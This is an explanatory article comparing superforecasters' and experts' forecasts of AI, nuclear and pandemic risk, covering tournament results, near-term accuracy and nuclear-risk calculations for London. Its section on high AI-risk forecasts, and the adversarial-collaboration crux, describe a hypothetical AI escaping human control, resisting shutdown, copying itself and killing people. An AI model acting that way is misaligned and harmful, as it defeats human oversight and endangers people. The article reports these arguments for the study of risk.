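The experts' AI figures are medians from only 30 AI specialists for catastrophe and 29 for extinction. The 0.55% comes from specialists in nuclear risk. For risks from any cause, the Institute gives a median for domain experts without specifying a field. Hadshar counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, but the usual figure for the tournament is 80.

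Participants never debated the figures for pathogens. The tournament's funders worried that discussion might spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about pathogens only once, in a survey after the tournament.

Measured in percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the Institute reports. In relative terms, they disagreed about equally on both, since the experts' median forecast for extinction was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons.

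Both groups seem to have had similar views on the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough, because the median forecaster may differ between the two questions, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity. For nuclear weapons, the same calculation gives about 2% for the superforecasters.

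The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave to extinction from any cause. They answered the question about any cause separately, and the medians for individual causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. Some may also have allowed for dangers that the organisers had not listed.

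Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was one in a million. In comments under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the research team reports that one superforecaster initially gave 21.9% and that the lowest forecast was exactly zero.

The groups' forecasts for AI moved closer together, in relative terms, as the period got longer.

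| Risk from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Extinction: experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

Despite these differences, the groups had similar priorities. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked how they would spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes, the experts again put AI first, but by the end of the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI risk was underfunded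 at the time, even though they considered nuclear weapons the larger problem overall.

### Arguments for low and high forecasts of AI risk

Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments by whether they favoured a lower or higher forecast. The low forecasts came mostly from superforecasters and the high ones mostly from experts.

People who gave low probabilities stressed how rarely anything kills a large share of humanity, and how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, which is twice as many survivors as the tournament's definition of extinction allowed. Another team argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

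They also expected armed forces to attack an AI that tried to take over mines and chip factories, and governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. They thought AI itself could help produce vaccines and other defences. Several teams added that AI enthusiasts had a long record of predicting human-level machines too early.

People with high forecasts thought that history was a poor guide to a technology that might improve itself. An AI that could do AI research could improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and soon be beyond human control. It might then release an engineered pathogen, start a nuclear war through military computer systems or take control of supply chains.

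In these scenarios, an AI could kill people without hating them. It would have a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off before it achieved its goal, and it could also kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to keep metal from corroding. Forecasters who gave high estimates expected companies and governments to hand over control because AI would be more efficient than people, and they thought a single careless developer could cause disaster. They also pointed to abilities that had surprised researchers, such as the simple arithmetic that the language model GPT-3 could do without being programmed to.

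The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people is a good reason to think extinction is unlikely, but it explains little of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. It hardly applies to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and the experts' median forecast for such a catastrophe was still 5.6 times the superforecasters'.

Different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive explain somewhat more. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians therefore fell from about nine to six. For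 extinction by 2200, the experts' median was 7% and the superforecasters' was 3%. Only 21 to 23 experts answered these questions, so the ratios are rough.

The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 13%. They gave 3.75% to "transformative AI" by then, which the survey defined as world output in one year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train such an AI. Using the superforecasters' own forecasts of hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, the model gives a probability of about 35%, about nine times their direct answer. They may have rejected Cotra's assumption about how much computing power is needed, or doubted that computing power would be enough.

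### Why months of argument changed few minds

The Institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed rather than weighing all of it impartially, especially on questions too far in the future for the outcome to embarrass them. Consistent with this, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

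Neither finding proves that they were biased. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next few years. And people of all opinions tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

The tournament's format also made persuasion difficult. In the discussion under the Institute's announcement, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. His teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then he had forgotten most of his reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another participant thought the subjects were too complicated for written comments and wanted to hold calls.

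Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying he would have preferred to concentrate on the main points of disagreement. The tournament also lost 51% of its experts and 19% of its superforecasters before the end, so many of the experts who could have changed a superforecaster's mind were no longer taking part.

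### Lower forecasts from people who understood others' views

People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This was true within both groups and for every source of risk. For AI, the median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Risk from AI | Everyone in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: experts | 12% | 3% |
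| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction: experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

This result is a reason to trust the lower forecasts if people who understand others' opinions are also better at predicting events. Hadshar cites evidence that the two skills go together for short-range questions, but it is unknown whether they do for forecasts decades ahead. Also, the best fifth of the AI experts included only five people.

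The superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than the experts did, but only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from familiarity. An expert with a low forecast could also have scored well just by assuming that the superforecasters agreed.

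### Selection, training and knowledge

Perhaps the experts were worried because people who fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers for a living. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Since knowledge of machine learning is of little help in predicting nuclear war, this suggests that part of the gap between the groups reflects a general tendency to expect the worst.

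The forecasts for nuclear war don't fit a simple version of this explanation. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the effective altruism movement, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. His estimate covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, yet the nuclear experts put the risk of extinction alone at 0.55%, so they weren't just repeating the movement's best-known estimate.

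The experts who took part may also have been more open to unconventional ideas than most experts. A commenter on the announcement suggests that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is a more unusual choice for a scientist than for a superforecaster. The tournament had no comparison group of academics from other fields, so this remains a guess.

The superforecasters may also have been cautious because they were used to short-term questions, where it is often accurate to assume that little will change. That assumption would make their forecasts worse if AI changed the world quickly. However, some good forecasters do worry about AI. Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent forecasting record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human interests) by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. This is not directly comparable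 with the superforecasters' 2.13%, because a takeover need not kill 10% of humanity, but the definitions alone probably don't explain a twelvefold difference.

Results on the tournament's short-term questions have not shown which group deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk.

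It is also doubtful that the superforecasters simply knew too little about AI. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament, and he did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so others may have had better-informed teammates.

The wording of the questions may have affected both groups' numbers. In a related survey, members of the public gave probabilities of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the groups on extinction by AI, but it would explain that gap only if it affected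 one group more than the other.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Institute tested whether people would agree more if they spent longer on a single risk. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The organisers found the worried participants, all domain experts, through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

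The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports the median probabilities they gave to an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) caused by AI before 2100.

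| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said they changed their forecasts for reasons unrelated to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort and misunderstanding are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. But the organisers had deliberately chosen people with strongly opposed views, who may be harder to persuade than most.

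The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said a demonstration of such abilities would worry them more. The other side would worry less if years passed without such a demonstration.

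Even so, resolving one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of opponents. The cruxes may overlap, so their effects can't simply be added.

An invented example shows why finding a good crux is hard. Erik gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance and a worrying test result a 60% chance. He would raise his catastrophe forecast to 28% if the result occurred and lower it to 8% if it did not. Sara gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the test result a 10% chance, and would move to 0.55% or 0.05%. Their catastrophe forecasts are 19.9 points apart. A worrying result would widen the gap to about 27 points, because Erik would move up much further than Sara. A reassuring result would narrow it to about 8 points.

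Neither Erik nor Sara can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction, or they would already have moved it. Weighted by the probabilities each of them assigns, Erik's two possible forecasts average 20% and Sara's average 0.1%. They can therefore expect a crux to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely it is. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants in the 2022 tournament agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks, which limits how much any short-term question can narrow the gap.

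The worried experts' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI pursue the goals they intended, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and evidence of AI seeking power. Economic growth and most measures of AI progress, which feature heavily in public debate, would have changed few minds on either side. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

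Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts expected humanity to do badly against something more intelligent, based on what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

In the comments on the Institute's summary, one reader defends the worried experts by arguing that sceptics can simply point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument to explain why it will happen. Another reader replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. This second reader assumes that people with a good record on short-term questions can also judge such arguments, which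 nobody has yet demonstrated.

The two sides were closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the worried experts gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried experts. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. Many of the sceptics still considered their own forecasts of existential risk worryingly high.

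## How near-term forecasts about AI and other risks turned out

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated risks for 2100 and also answered shorter-term questions about AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the participants' scores on them that September. Because the same people had estimated the risk of human extinction, the scores make it possible to check whether the accurate forecasters were more or less worried about it than the inaccurate ones.

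### How the groups scored

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. A gap of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The comparison includes experts' forecasts only on questions in their own field, so guesses outside their expertise did not lower their score. With only 38 questions, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in skill between the groups.

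Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of this gap may be due to effort, since the participants had spent months on the questions.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The social scientists who forecast American life during the pandemic had the same difficulty. The Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

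Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which put it at roughly the 84th percentile. That improvement was more than five times the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. On these questions, a policymaker who extended past trends would have done about as well as one who consulted 169 forecasters. Trend extrapolation doesn't help with extinction, because extending a record with no extinctions gives a probability of zero at every date.

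### Why uneventful questions flatter cautious forecasters

Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a 5% chance of happening within two years. Nadia correctly gives each of them 5%, and Tom gives each 1%. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten happens, in which case Nadia's Brier score is 0.0025 and Tom's is 0.0001. If one disaster happens, Nadia scores 0.093 and Tom 0.098. Nadia's forecasts are better and would score better in the long run, but Tom is more likely to be ahead after any single set of ten. The no-change rule, which gives every disaster 0%, gets a perfect score if none happens.

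Forecasters who usually expect little to happen can do well on near-term questions about risks without knowing anything about the dangers involved, but only until something changes, as AI did between 2022 and 2025.

### Faster progress in AI, slower progress in climate technology

The Institute calculated the probability each group had given to four AI results that occurred. Three are scores on tests for language models. MATH has competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

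| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts had given each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, multiplying the individual probabilities gives the chance of all four happening as about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65.

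But the four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster would have got all four right or all four wrong depending on whether they foresaw that improvement. Counted as a single test, the results favour the experts by a factor of two to four. This is evidence that the experts understood the direction of AI better, but it is much weaker than four independent wins would be.

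The forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction for two climate technologies: green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

| In 2024 | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in tonnes | 10,000 | 320,000 | 600,000 |

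For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups expected hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and again the experts were further off.

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. This helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall despite their very different views of AI progress. Raising every forecast of technological progress would therefore have improved the AI answers but made the climate answers worse.

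People who follow a technology closely may tend to expect it to advance quickly, whatever it is. If so, some of the experts' greater accuracy on AI came from optimism that happened to be right in that field. The published results do not show how much came from this optimism and how much from better knowledge of AI.

### Accuracy and the forecasts for 2100

The Institute then divided the participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' forecasts of risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter was neither clearly less worried nor more worried than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and the forecasts of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This comparison therefore didn't support the superforecasters' lower forecasts over the experts' higher ones, or the reverse.

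In this tournament, the people who gave low forecasts did not have a better record than those who gave high ones, which removes a common argument for the low forecasts. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower forecasts, but this is now a weaker argument for low forecasts. The Institute has since measured accuracy about events directly, and the more accurate participants did not give lower forecasts.

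The result is not strong evidence for the experts' forecasts of AI risk either. The experts were more accurate about AI benchmarks, but a person can correctly expect language models to improve quickly and still be wrong about whether they will kill anyone.

A correlation close to zero does not show that accuracy on short-term questions is irrelevant to long-term ones. One reason is that 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and an imprecise measure hides real relationships. In the simplest case,

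observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two similar sets of questions. If the reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, 0.15 is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, and anything weaker would look like nothing. The number of separate tests was also smaller than 38, because many of the questions depended on the same developments.

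The mix of questions also matters. Suppose some people are cautious by temperament and give low probabilities to anything dramatic, whether an olympiad medal in 2025 or extinction in 2100. They score well on questions about rare events that did not happen, which links accuracy with low estimates of risk, but badly on the AI questions, which links accuracy with high estimates. When a tournament includes both kinds of question, the two links can cancel out. A tournament with more questions about AI benchmarks might have found that accurate forecasters were more worried about AI, and one with more questions about wars might have found the opposite, even with the same participants.

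The scored questions also had deadlines within about three years, far short of 2100. The Institute concludes only that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence so far about whose long-term forecasts to trust more.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the dangers of AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The outcome depends on Bostrom's judgement as well as on the technology. Other questions cover American spending on computing research, labour force participation in rich countries, global temperature and the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups also expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. Forecasters can again do well on several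 of these questions by expecting nothing to happen.

### Forecasts of a virology milestone

The tournament's participants made their AI forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which partly excuses their underestimating the speed of AI progress. Specialists and superforecasters underestimated it again in the winter of 2024–25, when it was already widely known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. About 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The Institute chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical tournaments. The survey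 took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a *Time* article on the website Wish Pittsburgh.

Most participants expected AI to match a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems that arise in virology experiments, only after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's model o3 could already match a group of top-performing virologists. Most forecasts were thus more than five years too late. It is slightly uncertain whether o3 strictly met the milestone, because the Institute's chart of the forecasts refers to AI outperforming the best of five teams, while its account of o3 refers to matching a group. The Institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Participants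 had expected most of the survey's milestones to be reached between 2030 and 2040.

Being wrong about the date matters more than usual because participants had also forecast how much the milestone would raise the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

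These two numbers reveal how unlikely the experts thought early success was. Let p be the probability that AI reaches the milestone in time, and r the risk if it does not. A consistent forecaster's overall risk is then

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r cannot be negative, p can be at most 20%. Medians from a group need not satisfy this equation exactly, but the result is consistent with the dates participants gave.

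The condition now appears to hold, but that alone does not justify replacing 0.3% with 1.5%. The experts gave the higher figure for a hypothetical world in which something they considered unlikely had happened. Some may now decide that the test was easier than they thought and that passing it means less, while others may keep to their number. The survey answers do not show how they would react. So far, only the forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked against outcomes, and even after 2028 there will be only one outcome to compare with the forecasts of an epidemic.

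The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about a randomised trial by the organisation Active Site. The trial tested whether language models help beginners do molecular biology in a real laboratory. Participants predicted the results and stated beforehand how each possible result would change their estimate of biological risk, so anyone can compare the changes they stated with the ones they make.

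### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Institute began a larger, more frequent survey, planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys meant to map the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public about AI. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters. Because the surveys are monthly, some questions resolve within weeks, and the panel can respond to the results.

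The clearest failure so far concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The Institute took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI. Forecasts varied widely, however, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

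The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader noted under the Institute's post that the hard section then had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, no model had solved more than one, but the four leading models had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the number that at least one AI could solve. Chance also has a large effect on scores in such a short test. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time, and when many companies compete, the record tends to go to a model that was both capable and lucky. But forecasters were predicting the record, so they should have allowed for luck.

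Forecasts made in the spring of 2026 were closer. They concerned METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

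All three medians are within half an hour of that result, but they were forecasts for December, and AI had nearly reached them by early May. For the experts' median to be exactly right, the record would have to rise by only about 10% in the remaining seven months, after doubling in under three weeks, so the forecasts probably put this progress too late. Some participants may also have known that result when they answered, because the survey stayed open until 11 May.

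Participants also forecast when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Their 2030 date is consistent with that forecast only if they expected progress to slow markedly, or if enough of them thought it might.

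Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the tournament. A few months earlier, the Institute had noted that the groups mostly agreed and that, when they disagreed, the experts tended to predict more progress. The superforecasters had also changed their views of AI's importance more than the experts had. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity.

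| Average rating | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

On a panel that rated AI's importance, the gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months. In 2022, four months of argument about AI's danger had hardly changed either group's views. News about what AI can do may have persuaded superforecasters more than arguments did, but the panel was a different set of people from the 2022 groups and rated importance rather than danger.

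Some of the panel's most quotable forecasts will be hard to score. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so participants were predicting one another's future opinions as well as the technology. Questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its launch report and post after readers noticed that it had misdescribed one such question.

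### Forecasts about AI forecasters

The panel has also predicted when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's benchmark of real questions about future events. In results published in February 2026, superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and wrote the article to dispute more excited accounts of the survey.

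Five months later, the Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable (De Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A tie does not fulfil the panel's prediction, but if AI moves ahead soon, all three groups will again have expected this too late, though the superforecasters will have been the closest.

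The newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual AI. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding more forecasters to a pool does not help if most of them are weak.

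These contests use ordinary questions with outcomes a few months away, much like those on which superforecasters earned their reputation. The blogger Scott Alexander, who talked to Institute staff for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), reports that nobody yet knows how far AI's success extends to other kinds of questions. About a year earlier, the Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The staff he talked to thought AI was improving at these but was still behind the best superforecasters. The survey on biological risk consisted largely of conditional questions, and none of its human participants' answers to them have been scored yet.

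## Nuclear war and human extinction by AI: what the estimates rest on

To estimate the risk of nuclear war or of human extinction by AI, some forecasters split the event into steps and estimate the probability of each. Others start from reference classes that resemble the event only loosely. Either way, one or two choices that the evidence doesn't settle can change the answer tenfold or more.

### A nuclear weapon on London

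In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) asked whether people should leave major cities. The group combined eight forecasters' estimates of the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. The calculation multiplies the probability of a deadly nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, the probability that a weapon then hits London, the probability that a well-informed person has not left by then, and the share of people there who would die:

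0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% = 0.0024%

That is about 24 in a million. For someone with fifty years left to live, it is an average loss of ten hours, and Samotsvety did not advise people to leave.

One of the forecasters, Nuño Sempere, has published how he reached the first number. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n years a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. Counting 69 years from 1953, he got 1/71, or 1.4% a year, and halved it because he thought the rule tends to overestimate. The result, 0.06% a month, is close to the group's 0.067%, but the calculation uses no information about the war in Ukraine.

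In the comments under *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), the forum version of the estimate, a reader objected that March 2022 was not an average month. The reader argued that someone flying during a winter storm should ask how often storms cancel flights, and wanted to compare that month with the Cuban missile crisis and a handful of similar cases. A member of Samotsvety thought the situation was much milder than those and proposed the invasions of Georgia, Crimea and Afghanistan as comparisons instead.

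Another reply set a limit on how far a crisis can raise the risk. Over any given period,

P(war | crisis) ≤ P(war) / P(crisis)

because the wars that follow a crisis cannot outnumber all wars. If a sensible forecaster would have given a serious worsening in Ukraine at least a 10% chance beforehand, then its arrival can raise the risk of nuclear war to at most ten times the earlier figure. The reasoning is sound, but it limits only the increase. If the earlier figure was too low, the limit is too low as well.

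The eight forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, so the highest was about a million times the lowest. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and averaged the rest using the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 24 in a million. The same method gives 3.1 in a million with all eight forecasts, so dropping two made the estimate nearly eight times as high.

One of the forecasters at first gave a 25% chance that the published figure was at least ten times too low, and later lowered this to 10%, including a 0.5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Even on the later numbers, if the estimate has a 90% chance of being right, a 9.5% chance of being ten times too low and a 0.5% chance of being a hundred times too low, the average risk is 2.35 times the published one.

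### Where the specialist disagreed

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-policy specialist who had worked on the US Senate's approval of the New START arms-control treaty, replied with his own estimate of each step. He was reluctant to put numbers on nuclear war but did so to find out where he and the forecasters differed. His overall estimate was 370 in a million.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
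|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly Russia–NATO nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| A well-informed person has not left | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Total risk | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

The estimates differ by no more than a factor of four at any step, but the differences are all in the same direction, so the totals differ by a factor of 15.

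The two sides nearly agreed on the first step, but for different reasons. Samotsvety thought the risk had fallen since the Cold War because governments had learned from close calls and had new ways to calm a crisis. Scoblic pointed out that the example they linked to, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963, and that most American–Russian arms-control agreements had since collapsed. He based his figure on a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, which gives 1.25% a year, or 0.10% a month.

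The gap in the third step came largely from a misunderstanding. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave London after nuclear war had begun in Europe, when the roads would be full. Samotsvety meant readers who had decided in advance which events would make them leave and would go much earlier. Scoblic accepted that such people would have a better chance of getting out, though he doubted that many would follow their plan or stay away for months. Replacing his 70% for this step with Samotsvety's 25% lowers his total to about 130 in a million. Samotsvety considered this within its own forecasters' range, but it is slightly above their highest published estimate.

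Samotsvety also criticised an earlier estimate, discussed by both sides, that put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. That figure was the arithmetic mean of several forecasts, and the geometric mean of the odds would have given 0.13%. Scoblic agreed that this should lower his estimate a little, but his 1.25% did not depend on the earlier figure, so the correction explains less of the gap than Samotsvety suggested.

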